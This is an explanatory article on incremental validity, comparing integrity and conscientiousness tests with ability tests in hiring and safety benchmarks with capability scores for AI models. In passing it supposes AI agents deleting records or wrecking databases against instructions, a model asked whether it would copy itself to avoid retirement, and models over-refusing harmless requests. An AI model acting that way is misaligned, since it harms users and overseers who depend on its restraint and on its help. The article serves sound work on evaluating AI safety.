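# Do disposition measures predict anything beyond general ability? Incremental validity in personnel selection and AI evaluation

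## What it means for a test to add information

Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction from adding a score to the predictors already in use. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of people, and it became most established in personnel selection, the study of how employers choose among applicants. Researchers who evaluate AI models now face the same problem. They score models on honesty, fairness or cooperation as well as on mathematics and coding, and it is often unclear how much they can learn about a model from its honesty score that they couldn't learn from its mathematics and coding scores.

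Suppose an employer already tests every applicant for general mental ability, which is what different cognitive tests measure in common. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, drew on 85 years of research and named this ability the most valid predictor of performance and learning among people hired without experience of the job. A vendor now offers the employer an integrity test, a questionnaire used to predict theft, rule-breaking and unreliability at work, and can show that high scorers tend to become better employees. To decide whether to buy it, the employer also needs to know how much more accurate its forecasts would be with both scores than with the ability score alone.

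A developer with a new AI model is in much the same position. The developer has the model's results on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and has summarised them in a single number, the capability score. Someone then proposes a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that its makers say measures a safety-relevant property. Running it takes computing time and staff. If the models that do well on it are the same ones that do well on everything else, the developer could have predicted the result from the capability score.

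### Criterion, validity, capability and disposition

The criterion is the later or outside behaviour that the tester wants a score to predict. For the employer, it might be a supervisor's rating after a year, or counterproductive work behaviour, meaning conduct that harms the employer or colleagues, such as theft, absence or sabotage. For the developer, it might be what the model does as an agent, when software lets it run commands and change files, such as whether it deletes records that nobody asked it to delete.

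The validity coefficient is the correlation between a score and the criterion. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that the score has no linear relationship with the criterion. If an employer tests 300 people, hires them, and finds a correlation of .30 between their integrity scores and their ratings a year later, the validity coefficient is .30. For AI models, the correlation is calculated across a model panel, the set of models under study. A researcher could give thirty models a safety benchmark, run each one as an agent on the same tasks, and correlate the benchmark scores with the share of tasks each model finishes without breaking a rule.

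Capability is what an AI model can do when it tries. Disposition, which many AI papers call "propensity", is what a person or model tends to do when several actions are within its ability. A bookkeeper may know how to falsify the accounts and never do it. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains. Most criteria worth predicting depend on both capability and disposition. For example, an agent may wreck a database because it ignored an instruction (disposition) or because it misread it (capability), and the damage looks the same.

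People can easily mistake a disposition score for the disposition itself, especially when the score comes from a questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a benchmark item that casts the model as a babysitter and has it choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. To choose correctly, the model needs to know little more than which answer is acceptable. They also contrast a tidy dilemma, in which a model learns that it will be retired tomorrow and must say whether it would copy itself, with what an agent inside a company would really receive, which is an email about a software upgrade mixed in with lunch plans and a fire safety policy. The agent would have to infer from that email that it was being replaced. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open. Whether or not they are right, a questionnaire answer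 is a predictor that somebody still has to check against conduct.

### Sechrest's recommendation

Lee Sechrest's *Incremental Validity* (1963), published in *Educational and Psychological Measurement*, gave the idea its name, but the idea was older. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual for industrial psychologists, required anyone with a new selection method to show that it predicted more accurately than the methods already in use and that it saved money after the cost of running it. Employers at the time relied on general impressions from application forms and interviews, and on pseudoscientific systems of character analysis.

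That requirement compares a new method with an old one. Incremental validity concerns how well the two predict together, so a new test can predict less well than the old one and still be worth adding. An integrity test, for example, might predict performance less well than an ability test but still correct some of its errors.

Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the modern idea of incremental validity to the 1950s, when some measurement specialists began to suggest that new tests for personnel decisions should add to what the best available methods could already predict. Sechrest extended this requirement to any test intended for applied use, whether in schools, clinics or hiring. He held that a test must improve on predictions from information that assessors collect easily and routinely, which included at least a brief case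 history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. Predicting better than chance was not enough, nor was agreeing with related tests and differing from unrelated ones. He also suggested that a test should contribute something beyond simpler and cheaper psychological tests.

Whether a test adds information depends on the baseline. A test may add a good deal to a short interview and nothing to an interview plus an ability test, so a claim of incremental validity needs to specify what the test is being added to. The criterion and the setting matter too. Hunsley and Meyer report a warning from Jerry Wiggins, who wrote a standard text on personality assessment in 1973, that a gain found where an outcome is common may not carry over to a place where it is rare, and that a real gain may be too small to justify the cost of the test. For very rare outcomes, such as embezzlement by employees,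 even a valid test is likely to bring only a tiny gain.

Psychologists praised the idea more than they used it. When Howard Garb reviewed clinical assessment in 1984, only 32 studies met his criteria, and researchers had never tested many common measures this way. Personnel selection became the exception, which Hunsley and Meyer attributed to its clearly defined prediction tasks, such as whether a new employee will succeed or leave, and to the money employers lose when they predict badly.

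### Predicting, being distinct, and adding something

People who promote a test tend to make one of three claims: that its score predicts the criterion, that the score is distinct from ability (discriminant validity), or that the score and ability together predict the criterion better than ability alone. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Employers and AI developers want to know whether a test adds information beyond what an ability measure gives them, and only the third claim addresses that.

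A score can predict the criterion and add nothing. Suppose an ability test correlates .50 with job performance, and a publisher sells a test of "practical judgement" that correlates .40 with performance. That is a respectable figure. But suppose the two tests also correlate .80 with each other. Multiply .50 by .80 and the result is .40, which is exactly the validity the new test would have if its only link to performance ran through ability. The employer's forecasts will be no better for including it. (The next section gives the general formulas.)

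The same thing can happen with AI models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. A benchmark of how carefully agents read instructions might therefore predict quite well how rarely they delete the wrong folder, but a developer would have made the same forecast from the models' capability scores alone.

A test that is distinct from ability doesn't necessarily add useful information either. A questionnaire about favourite holiday destinations would probably have almost no correlation with general mental ability, but it would be useless for predicting theft. Ren and colleagues' main finding is that many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability, but they also caution that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality.

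A low correlation can also come from a test's format rather than from disposition. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. They sorted the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal by scoring format: multiple choice, exact matching of a free answer, or grading by another language model. Benchmarks that shared a format tended to rank models alike, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of sharing a concept. So a safety benchmark may rank models differently from capability benchmarks partly because a language model grades it.

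A new score can predict performance and be distinct from ability, yet add nothing to an ability test. Suppose the ability test still correlates .50 with performance, and the new score correlates .60 with ability and .30 with performance. Lawson and Robins (2021), in *Sibling Constructs*, give .20 to .60 as the typical range for correlations between measures of related but separate traits, though they insist that these are not hard cut-offs. By that standard the new score is barely distinct, but it is a valid predictor and 64% of its variance is independent of ability. Yet .50 times .60 is .30, so once again the score's correlation with ability fully accounts for its validity, and the independent part is unrelated to performance. Inferring that a valid and distinct score adds something is safe in one special case, when the score is uncorrelated with ability, because whatever it predicts is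 then new.

OR-Bench is a benchmark of over-refusal, a model's habit of turning down harmless requests. In the data of Desai and colleagues, its ranking of models was much closer to the rankings from other over-refusal benchmarks than to those from benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. This is good evidence that it measures something distinct from capability. But they compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks. We would need data on deployed assistants to learn whether an OR-Bench score predicts how often an assistant turns away legitimate customers, and whether it does so better than a capability score.

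Researchers studying a second predictor generally assume that the two scores will be combined with statistically optimal weights. Employers often just add the scores, or make applicants clear one cut-off and then another. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) identifies settings where these simpler rules eliminate the second predictor's contribution or even make the combined forecast worse.

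### The jangle fallacy

Much of the confusion between these claims comes from the names of measures. The jangle fallacy is the belief that two measures capture different things because they have different names. Lawson and Robins trace the term to Truman Kelley's 1927 writing on educational measurement. The related jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is the belief that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name.

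The standard modern example of jangle is grit, which its proponents define as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. It overlaps with conscientiousness, a much older concept, which is the personality trait of being organised, dependable and persistent. Self-report measures of the two have correlations as high as .77. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) illustrates the overlap with the statement "I finish whatever I begin", which can carry either label. The paper also cites an analysis of one American database of psychological tests that counted more than 38,000 constructs, most of them rarely used, which leaves ample room for this sort of duplication.

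A safety benchmark that measures reasoning under another name would be an example of jangle, and Desai and colleagues make a fair case that BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, is one. A typical item mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that just reasons poorly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them. Across the panel, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Some of that gap may be jingle, since benchmarks labelled "bias" often agree poorly with one another, not just with BBQ. Still, the design of the item makes jangle plausible, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report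 when they release a commercial model.

Lawson and Robins say that a gain in prediction does not by itself show that a test measures something different, and they mention measurement error as one complication. Suppose two ability tests of the same kind each correlate .40 with job performance and .70 with each other. Used together, they correlate about .43 with performance, because each contains random error and a combination of the two contains less of it. If the second test were labeled an integrity test, that small gain would look like evidence of a disposition.

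Lawson and Robins also say that whether one measure adds to another depends heavily on the outcome, so they recommend testing a wide range of outcomes. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, proposes stating in advance which outcomes should correlate equally with the two measures and which should not. For example, if an integrity test measures integrity, it should be more closely related to theft than an ability test is, and less closely related to how fast people learn a new job. If it is only an ability test with a new label, it would relate to both outcomes as the existing ability test does.

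## How the gain in prediction is calculated

Researchers measure what a disposition score adds by comparing two sets of forecasts for the same people or models. Suppose an employer has ability scores, integrity scores and later performance ratings for 300 employees. An analyst first fits a regression equation that predicts each rating from ability alone, choosing the weight on ability that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The analyst then fits a second equation with one weight for ability and another for integrity. The integrity test's increment is how much closer the second set of forecasts is to the ratings.

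The two equations are nested, meaning the larger one contains everything in the smaller one. Psychologists call the procedure hierarchical regression, though the University of Virginia Library's *Hierarchical Linear Regression* describes it as a framework for comparing models rather than a statistical method. Predictive accuracy is usually measured by R, the correlation between the forecasts and the actual ratings. With ability as the only predictor, R is the ability test's validity coefficient. R² is the share of the variance in ratings that the forecasts account for.

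Researchers enter the ability score into the regression before the disposition score. Hunsley and Meyer call this a stringent test, because anything both scores could have predicted is then attributed to ability. They advise against stepwise regression, in which software picks the order from the correlations in the sample, because that order is likely to reflect chance features of the sample.

### The formula

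An analyst who lacks the individual records can still calculate the gain from three correlations. Let A be the validity of the ability score, D the validity of the disposition score, and X the correlation between the two scores. Then

R² = (A² + D² − 2ADX) / (1 − X²)

Ability alone has an R² of A². Subtracting that and rearranging leaves the gain:

Gain in R² = (D − AX)² / (1 − X²)

As with the test of "practical judgement", the product AX is the validity the disposition score would have if it were related to the criterion only through ability. The gain depends on how far the score's actual validity is above or below AX. If the two scores are uncorrelated, X is zero and the first formula simplifies to R² = A² + D².

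### Integrity and conscientiousness tests

Schmidt and Hunter (1998) averaged results over many studies and put the validity of ability tests at .51 and of integrity tests at .41. They took the correlation between the two as zero, so R² is the sum of the squared validities, .26 + .17 = .43. R is therefore about .65, a gain of .14 over ability alone. Adding a conscientiousness test instead, with a validity of .31, raises R from .51 to about .60, a gain of .09.

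A test that predicts performance better on its own can still add less to an ability test. Schmidt and Hunter's table also includes work sample tests, in which applicants do part of the job, such as repairing defective electric motors. These had a validity of .54, well above the integrity test's .41. But they correlated .38 with ability, and the two together had a validity of only .63.

The gain in R is the figure to use for deciding whether a test is worth buying. In the standard formula, the extra value per hire per year is the gain in R multiplied by the standard deviation of performance in dollars and by the average standardised score of the people hired. Schmidt and Hunter put that standard deviation at 40% of salary or more, so at least $16,000 in a $40,000 job. If the employer hires the top half of applicants, their average standardised score is about .80, and a gain of .14 is worth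 about $1,800 per hire per year before the cost of testing. Because value is proportional to R in this formula, Schmidt and Hunter treat the integrity test's 27% increase in validity (a gain of .14 on .51) as a 27% increase in practical value. Hunsley and Meyer mention that a reviewer of their article found this controversial because it suggests that nothing else about a test's usefulness needs examining.

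The gain in R² is the share of the variance in performance that the new score accounts for and ability does not. It is .17 for integrity and .10 for conscientiousness. Hunsley and Meyer propose judging the size of the gain by its square root, the semipartial correlation. They regard .30 as ideal for a second predictor and .15 to .20 as reasonable for a third, since by then most new measures overlap with those already in the equation. The semipartial correlations for integrity and conscientiousness are .41 and .31, both above .30.

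The partial correlation indicates how closely the disposition score goes with the criterion among people of equal ability. The analyst predicts integrity from ability, predicts performance from ability, keeps the errors from both, and correlates the two sets of errors. The formula is

Partial correlation = (D − AX) / √((1 − A²)(1 − X²))

The partial correlation for the integrity test is .48. It is higher than the semipartial correlation of .41 because it concerns only the variance in performance that ability left unexplained. A partial correlation can therefore make a small contribution look large. If ability already predicted performance at .95, a partial correlation of .48 would mean a gain in R² of only about .02.

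Studies of AI models often use ranks, which reduce the influence of one or two extreme models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks of agent safety. They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. They ranked the models on safety, capability and the outside behaviour, then removed from the safety and outside-behaviour ranks what capability rank could predict. The correlation between what was left of the two is the partial correlation.

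### Two invented safety scores

Suppose the criterion is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without breaking a rule, and a capability score correlates .60 with it. A developer is considering two safety benchmarks. One correlates .45 with the criterion and .80 with the capability score. The other correlates .30 with the criterion and is uncorrelated with the capability score.

The overlapping benchmark has a higher validity than the independent one (.45 versus .30) but adds less to the prediction from general ability. General ability has a validity of .60 and correlates .80 with the overlapping benchmark, so that correlation alone would give the benchmark a validity of .60 × .80 = .48. Its actual validity differs by only .03, so adding it raises R² by .0025 and leaves R at .60 to two decimals. Adding the independent benchmark raises R² by .09, from .36 to .45, and R from .60 to .67.

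| Score added | Its own validity | Correlation with ability or capability | R with both scores | Gain in R | Gain in R² | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test | .41 | 0 | .65 | .14 | .17 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness test | .31 | 0 | .60 | .09 | .10 | .36 |
| Overlapping safety benchmark | .45 | .80 | .60 | .002 | .0025 | −.06 |
| Independent safety benchmark | .30 | 0 | .67 | .07 | .09 | .38 |

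The overlapping benchmark accounts for 0.25% of the variance in the criterion when the developer enters it after capability, but would account for 20% if it were entered first. Hunsley and Meyer describe an index of this overlap, the percentage of a score's predictive variance that it shares with the predictors already in use. The index is about 99% for the overlapping benchmark and zero for the independent one.

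These results also depend on using the best possible weights. If the developer standardised the capability and overlapping benchmark scores and added them up, the total would correlate only .55 with the criterion, which is worse than capability alone. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* warns about this kind of loss.

None of these figures shows whether a gain could be due to chance. For that, researchers use the F-test. When one score joins one existing predictor in a sample of n cases,

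F = (gain in R²) × (n − 3) / (1 − R²)

A large F means that a gain of this size would be unlikely if the new score really added nothing. With 30 models, the independent benchmark's gain has an F of 4.4, just above the 4.2 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 20 models, the same gain has an F of 2.8, well short of significance. Wang and colleagues used about 20 models in their comparisons with outside behaviour, and estimated that they would have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it was at least about .62. In large samples, even a useless gain can be statistically significant, as the overlapping benchmark's would be with 1,000 cases.

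### Negative correlations and suppression

A safety score that falls as capability rises may still contain nothing new. Suppose the overlapping benchmark reported the share of tasks on which a model behaves unsafely, instead of the share on which it behaves safely. The information would be identical, but every correlation with the score would change sign. Its correlation with capability would be −.80 and its validity would be −.45. The product AX would be −.48, the gap would still be .03, and the gain would still be .0025.

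A score that has a strong negative correlation with capability can still add to prediction. If the validity of that unsafe-action score were −.20 instead of −.45, the gap would be .28 and R would rise to .76. So a developer can't use the correlation with capability alone, whatever its sign, to tell how much a score adds.

The formula also shows that a score with no validity of its own can improve prediction, an effect called suppression. Suppose applicants take an ability test under a tight time limit. Fast readers do better on it, but the job involves little reading. The ability test correlates .50 with performance. A reading-speed test correlates .50 with the ability test and zero with performance. Here D is zero and AX is .25, so the gain in R² is .08 and R rises from .50 to .58. Reading speed gets a negative weight in the equation, which lowers the forecasts for applicants whose ability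 scores were raised a lot by fast reading. This improves the forecasts by correcting the ability score for reading speed, so the gain is not evidence that reading speed itself is related to performance.

Suppression can happen even when all three correlations are positive. *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* (Allison, 2022) gives an example in which one predictor correlates .40 with the outcome, the other correlates .20, and the two correlate .60 with each other. Since .40 times .60 is .24, which is more than .20, the weaker predictor's weight is negative and the stronger one's weight rises from .40 to about .44.

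The overlapping safety benchmark is another such case, because .48 is more than .45. Its weight is about −.08, so among equally capable models, the equation predicts slightly worse conduct for those with higher safety scores, although high scorers behave better across the whole panel. A researcher who reported only that the benchmark "added significantly" would mislead readers. The report also needs to give the sign of the weight or of the partial correlation.

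### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many important criteria have only two values, such as whether an employee steals or whether an agent deletes the customer database. Analysts usually fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the event for each case, and measure accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of .5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

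If four of ten agents delete a file they were told to keep, pairing each of the four with each of the other six makes 24 pairs. If an equation using capability alone predicts a higher risk for the agent that deleted the file in 18 of those pairs, its AUROC is 18/24, or .75. If adding a disposition score raises that to 21 pairs, the AUROC rises to .875, a gain of .125.

A new predictor raises the AUROC less when the existing forecasts are already good. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (Enserro and Miller, 2025) describes this as a paradox, since a predictor can be statistically significant yet barely change the AUROC. *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) reports the same pattern in simulations. For example, suppose offenders average half a standard deviation higher than non-offenders on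 a new score. If scores are normally distributed, equally spread in both groups and unrelated to the existing predictor within each group, the new score adds about .14 to an existing AUROC of .50, .025 to one of .76 and .006 to one of .92.

Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, noticed that medical researchers often tested a new marker for significance twice, once in the regression and once by comparing the two AUROCs, and got conflicting answers. In one study, body mass index was a significant predictor of high-grade prostate cancer (p = .001), but the rise in AUROC from .718 to .725 was not significant (p = .6). Vickers and colleagues then simulated datasets of 500 patients. When the new marker had no predictive value, the standard AUROC comparison found a significant gain in at most 0.6% of runs, where a proper test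 would find one in 5%. This caution also made the comparison more likely to miss a real marker. In one setting with a weak but real marker, the regression test detected it 60% of the time and the AUROC comparison only 10%. They advise testing the new score once, in the regression, and using the AUROC only to describe how much the forecasts improve. Enserro and Miller recommend reporting that improvement with a bootstrap interval, which is calculated by redrawing the sample many times with replacement and seeing how much the gain varies.

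### Checking the gain on new data

Adding a predictor to an equation fitted to the same cases can't lower R², because the analyst can always give the new predictor a weight of zero. Almost any column of numbers will get some weight by chance. With 20 models and a capability score that correlates .60 with the criterion, a column of random numbers would raise R² by about .036 on average, which is 14 times the gain from the overlapping benchmark. Testing many scores increases the risk of mistaking chance for a real gain. If a developer tests ten worthless and unrelated benchmarks, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is about 40%.

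The remedy is to fit both equations on some cases and compare their forecasts on others. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the sample into, say, five parts, fits the equations on four, forecasts the outcomes in the fifth, and repeats until every part has been forecast. A predictor that only fitted noise will not improve these forecasts and may make them worse.

*Putting Psychology to the Test* (Rocca and Yarkoni, 2021) gives an example from a large replication project. Participants imagined that they had either paid for a football ticket or got it free, then said how likely they would be to attend the game on a freezing day. The difference between the two groups was highly significant and accounted for 2% of the variance in the full sample. On held-out participants the R² was −.02, so the forecasts were worse than guessing the average for everyone. At individual sites the fitted R²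 reached .08. Of the 15 sites with a significant result, 14 had a negative R² on held-out participants. Another effect from the same project, in which an unrealistically high or low number shifted people's estimates of the height of Mount Everest, had an R² of .57 both when fitted and on held-out participants.

Even a predictor with a real effect can make predictions worse in a small sample, because the analyst may estimate its weight badly. Hamaker, Mulder and van IJzendoorn (2020), in *Description, prediction and causation*, cite a mathematical result that a simpler equation can predict better than the one that generated the data.

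Correcting for overfitting doesn't always remove the gain in prediction. *Association of the prognostic nutritional index with in-hospital adverse cardiovascular events* (2026) added a nutrition index to a clinical model for 367 patients with acute heart failure, and the AUROC rose from .776 to .829. After a bootstrap correction for overfitting, the figures were .752 and .803. Overfitting had inflated both figures by about the same amount, so the gain hardly changed.

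Panels of AI models are much smaller than that, and their members are not independent. Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so it makes sense to hold out all of one developer's models at a time. In Wang and colleagues' early results from seven models, two safety measures had a rank correlation of −.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +.02. When they left out one developer at a time, it ranged from −.22 to +.39, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative.

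## Integrity and conscientiousness tests compared with mental ability tests

Personnel psychologists have given integrity tests to hundreds of thousands of workers and job applicants, while comparisons of AI models rely on tiny samples. But the best-known gains in R over an ability test, .14 for an integrity test and .09 for a conscientiousness test, come from combining correlations from studies of different people. Far fewer studies have given both kinds of test to the same people and then tracked their performance.

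### Overt and personality-based tests

An overt integrity test contains direct questions about dishonesty. Applicants say how common they think theft is, how easy it would be, how harshly employers should punish it and what might excuse it. One question might be whether a cashier who borrows twenty dollars from the till and returns it the next day should lose the job. On some overt tests, applicants are also asked to admit to things they have stolen. Many early overt tests came out of the polygraph industry.

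Developers of personality-based integrity tests disguise the tests' purpose by asking about habits and feelings that have no obvious connection with stealing, such as whether the applicant enjoys taking risks, often got into trouble at school or tends to leave dull jobs unfinished. They want to predict absence, lateness, drug use and violence as well as theft.

Publishers say that their personality-based tests measure moral reasoning, hostility, work ethic, depression, energy level and many other things. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, suspected that the tests differed mostly in their labels, which would make this another case of the jangle fallacy. They thought the tests might all measure the negative end of conscientiousness, which includes carelessness and rule-breaking. They came to suspect the same of overt tests, partly because those tests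 predicted misconduct in general better than they predicted theft.

Integrity tests probably measure more than conscientiousness. According to Schmidt and Hunter, they measure mostly conscientiousness but also some agreeableness and emotional stability, which could explain why they predict job performance better than conscientiousness tests do. Laginess (2017), in *Mapping Integrity in the Domain of Trait Personality*, compared several rival accounts of what the tests measure, including honesty-humility, a trait that some personality researchers separate from conscientiousness. Whichever account is right, the two kinds of test overlap enough that an employer who already uses an integrity test should not expect a conscientiousness test to add another .09 to validity.

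### Where the validity of .41 comes from

Ones and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and corrects the average for known sources of error. They gathered published studies and wrote to or telephoned the publishers and developers of all 43 integrity tests that an earlier review had found in use in the United States. The journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), covers 665 validity coefficients and 576,460 data points. A third of the coefficients (222) concern job performance, and the rest concern counterproductive work behaviour.

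Only 247 of the 665 coefficients came from the published literature. Many of the rest came from test publishers, who have an interest in good results. Ones and colleagues found practically no difference in validity between published and unpublished studies. This is some reassurance that journals didn't favor studies with higher validities, but the comparison can't show whether test publishers withheld studies with weaker results.

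The average validity over all 222 performance coefficients was .34. The figure of .41 comes from 23 coefficients, covering 6,674 people, for applicants who took the test and were later rated by supervisors. Using the higher figure is reasonable, since an employer who buys the test will use it in the same way, but it affects the increment a good deal, as the table shows. The last two columns assume an ability test with a validity of .51 and no correlation between the two tests.

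| Who took the integrity test | Coefficients | People | Validity | R with both tests | Gain in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, whom supervisors rated later | 23 | 6,674 | .41 | .65 | .14 |
| Employees, whom supervisors rated later | 20 | 6,118 | .26 | .57 | .06 |
| Employees, whom supervisors rated at the same time | 63 | 8,264 | .37 | .63 | .12 |
| Everyone, with any measure of performance | 222 | 63,500 | .34 | .61 | .10 |

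The tests did best with applicants, which is a little surprising because applicants have the most reason to answer dishonestly. Ones and colleagues concluded that faking, however common, does not destroy the tests' validity. They also found that the 23 applicant results varied no more than expected from chance and measurement error, so they treated .41 as applicable across workplaces.

One study that followed 6,884 people found an uncorrected correlation of only .15 between integrity scores and supervisors' later ratings. Neither average can include this study, because it has more people than either the entire applicant group or the entire group of employees with later ratings. If its participants were applicants, adding them would lower the .41 to roughly .33, and the gain over ability would be about .10.

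The .41 is also a corrected figure. Ones and colleagues adjusted it for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, whose reliability they put at .52, and for range restriction, the narrowing of score differences that occurs when researchers study only selected people. On average, the standard deviation of integrity scores in the restricted samples was 81% of its value among applicants. Reversing both corrections gives a raw correlation of about .25.

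### How Schmidt and Hunter combined separate studies

Schmidt and Hunter calculated their R of .65 from three correlations, which they took from different bodies of research. The ability test's validity came from an analysis for the US Department of Labor of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The integrity test's validity came from the 23 applicant coefficients. They cited research by Ones and her colleagues for the zero correlation between the two tests.

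The evidence that integrity tests have a correlation close to zero with mental ability looks fairly good. In their 1992 report, Ones and colleagues listed several small correlations. An overt test correlated −.02 and −.03 with general mental ability. The Personnel Reaction Blank, a personality-based test from the 1950s, correlated −.05 with vocabulary. The Hogan Reliability Scale, also personality-based, correlated .07 with the quantitative part of the US military's aptitude test and −.09 with the verbal part. Ones and colleagues used these results to justify assuming a correlation of zero. They calculated the same combined validity of .65 that Schmidt and Hunter later made famous, but called the calculation preliminary and described the gain as the expected maximum.

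Even a modest positive correlation between integrity and ability tests would shrink this maximum gain. If they correlated .20, the same two validities would give an R of .60 and a gain of .09. At .38, the figure for work sample tests, the gain would be .05, and at .80 there would be no gain. Work sample tests would add .23 instead of .12 if they were uncorrelated with ability. Integrity tests therefore rank high in Schmidt and Hunter's table more because they overlap little with ability than because they predict performance well.

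Some of the other zeros in that table have much weaker support. Schmidt and Hunter had no data on how reference checks correlate with ability, so they used zero and acknowledged that any larger figure would reduce the gain. They also used zero for years of education, although they put its correlation with ability at about .55 in the general population. They thought the correlation was much lower among people applying for the same job, but probably not zero, and warned that even their gain of .01 for education was likely too high.

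The two figures also cover different kinds of job. The .51 for ability tests applies to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual work and upper-level clerical work, which make up 62% of jobs in the United States. The .41 for integrity tests is an average over jobs of every level. The validity of ability tests varies with level, from .58 in professional and managerial jobs to .23 in completely unskilled ones.

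If integrity tests had a validity of .41 in all jobs, they would add .13 to R in professional and managerial jobs and .24 in unskilled jobs, where R would rise from .23 to .47. But across all study designs, Ones and colleagues estimated their validity at .45 for jobs of low complexity, .32 for medium and .46 for high, though the last figure comes from only 754 people. Using .32 instead of .41 would reduce the gain in medium-complexity jobs to .09. That may be too low, because the .32 includes studies of current employees, for whom the tests tended to predict performance less well.

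In a 2016 working paper covering 100 years of research, Schmidt, In-Sue Oh and Jonathan Shaffer updated the table. They estimated the validity of ability tests at .65, integrity tests at .46, and the two together at .78. The estimate for ability tests rose largely because the paper used a new correction for range restriction. If the two kinds of test were uncorrelated, the combined validity would be .80, so .78 implies a positive correlation of about .05.

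Adding an integrity test to a mental ability test raised validity by .13, almost the same gain as in 1998, but this was 20% of the ability test's validity, down from 27%. The validity of conscientiousness tests fell from .31 to .22, and the gain from adding one fell from .09 to .05. Most other methods also added less than they had in 1998. Later researchers have revised several of these figures downward.

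### Training and counterproductive behaviour

All these gains concern overall job performance, which usually means a supervisor's opinion. In studies of training, the criterion is usually an objective measure of how much people learned. Ability tests predict this better (.56) and integrity tests slightly less well (.38, from eight studies of 2,364 people). If the tests are uncorrelated, R with both is .68, a gain of .12. Conscientiousness tests have a validity of .30 for training and raise R to .64, a gain of .08. (Schmidt and Hunter print .67 and .65 for the two combinations, which don't quite match their own inputs.)

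So disposition measures improve predictions of training performance nearly as much as predictions of job performance. By contrast, a structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the replies, adds .12 to the validity of an ability test for job performance but only .03 for training.

Most employers who buy an integrity test want to prevent theft and other misconduct. The tests' average validity for counterproductive behaviour was even higher, at .47 over the 443 coefficients, but this average combines very different kinds of study. Validity was .58 when people reported their own misconduct and .32 when the evidence came from outside sources, such as company records, cash shortages or supervisors' reports.

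The most extreme correlation, .99 after correction, comes from employees who took an overt test and admitted to various kinds of misconduct at about the same time. Taken at face value, this means the test and the admissions ranked people almost identically, which isn't so surprising when both are questionnaires about the respondent's own honesty. As Ones and colleagues argue, it is evidence that overt tests measure what they are supposed to measure, but an employer can't count on similar accuracy when predicting what applicants will do. None of the studies of admissions that Ones and colleagues could classify in detail tested people first and collected the admissions later.

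Outside evidence of theft is also flawed, because many thieves are never caught. Ones and colleagues leave open whether it is a better criterion than admissions. They cite research on juvenile delinquents in which admissions correlated about .50 with actual behaviour, so admissions have some value as evidence. Applicants may be less forthcoming than employees, though. The correlation between overt tests and admitted theft was .54 among employees and .42 among applicants.

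An employer choosing among applicants needs studies that tested applicants and later used outside evidence to measure misconduct. In those studies, the validity for misconduct in general was .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based tests. The .29 comes from 62 studies of 76,835 applicants, and the validity hardly varied between them. The .39 is harder to trust because the validity of overt tests was only .09 in otherwise similar studies of current employees, and Ones and colleagues could not explain the difference.

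For theft alone, the validity of overt tests was .13. Companies detect theft unreliably, which may explain part of the gap between this figure and .39, but it can't explain all of it. Ones and colleagues had corrected the theft figure using the average reliability of misconduct measures in general, which was .69. If the reliability of theft records were as low as .30, the corrected validity would still be only .20. They took the gap as evidence that overt tests don't measure a specific tendency to steal.

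To convert these validities into increments, we need to know how well ability predicts misconduct. If it doesn't, the integrity test's full validity is incremental. Suppose instead that ability correlates .20 with good conduct and zero with the integrity test. An overt test would then raise R from .20 to .44 for misconduct in general, a larger gain than the .14 for job performance. For theft alone, it would raise R only to .24. An employer who mainly wants to reduce theft may therefore get much less from the test than the usual figures suggest.

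### People who took both kinds of test

In the US Army's Project A, a research programme of the 1980s, researchers gave the same soldiers tests of mental ability and a questionnaire about temperament, then measured several sides of their performance. They could therefore compare the two measures without combining separate studies. The questionnaire covered dependability and the drive to achieve, both parts of conscientiousness, but it was not an integrity test. Jeffrey McHenry and colleagues reported results in 1990 for about 4,000 soldiers in nine jobs.

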